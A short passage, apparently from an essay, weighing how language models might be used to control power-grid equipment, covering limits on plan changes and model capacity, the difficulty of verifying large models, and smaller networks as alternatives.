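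Besides limiting single actions, the utility's code should limit how often the plan can change, because switching between two safe plans every minute could wear out breakers or disturb voltage. Capping how much capacity one version of the model can control would also help, as it would for inverters and batteries, because one misreading could lead fifty utilities to make bad choices during the same storm.

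Limiting a language model's outputs to "trip" and "don't trip" would do very little to justify using it as a relay, because no outside check could correct a wrong choice in time. The model's authority would have to rest on evidence that it chooses correctly. That evidence would be harder to get than for a small neural network, because formal verification works poorly on models the size of a language model.

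Narrowing the interface also removes much of the reason for using a general model. A small network could choose the battery's output just as well, and engineers might be able to prove how it behaves. The switching example is more promising because a small network can't easily read notes and weather reports.
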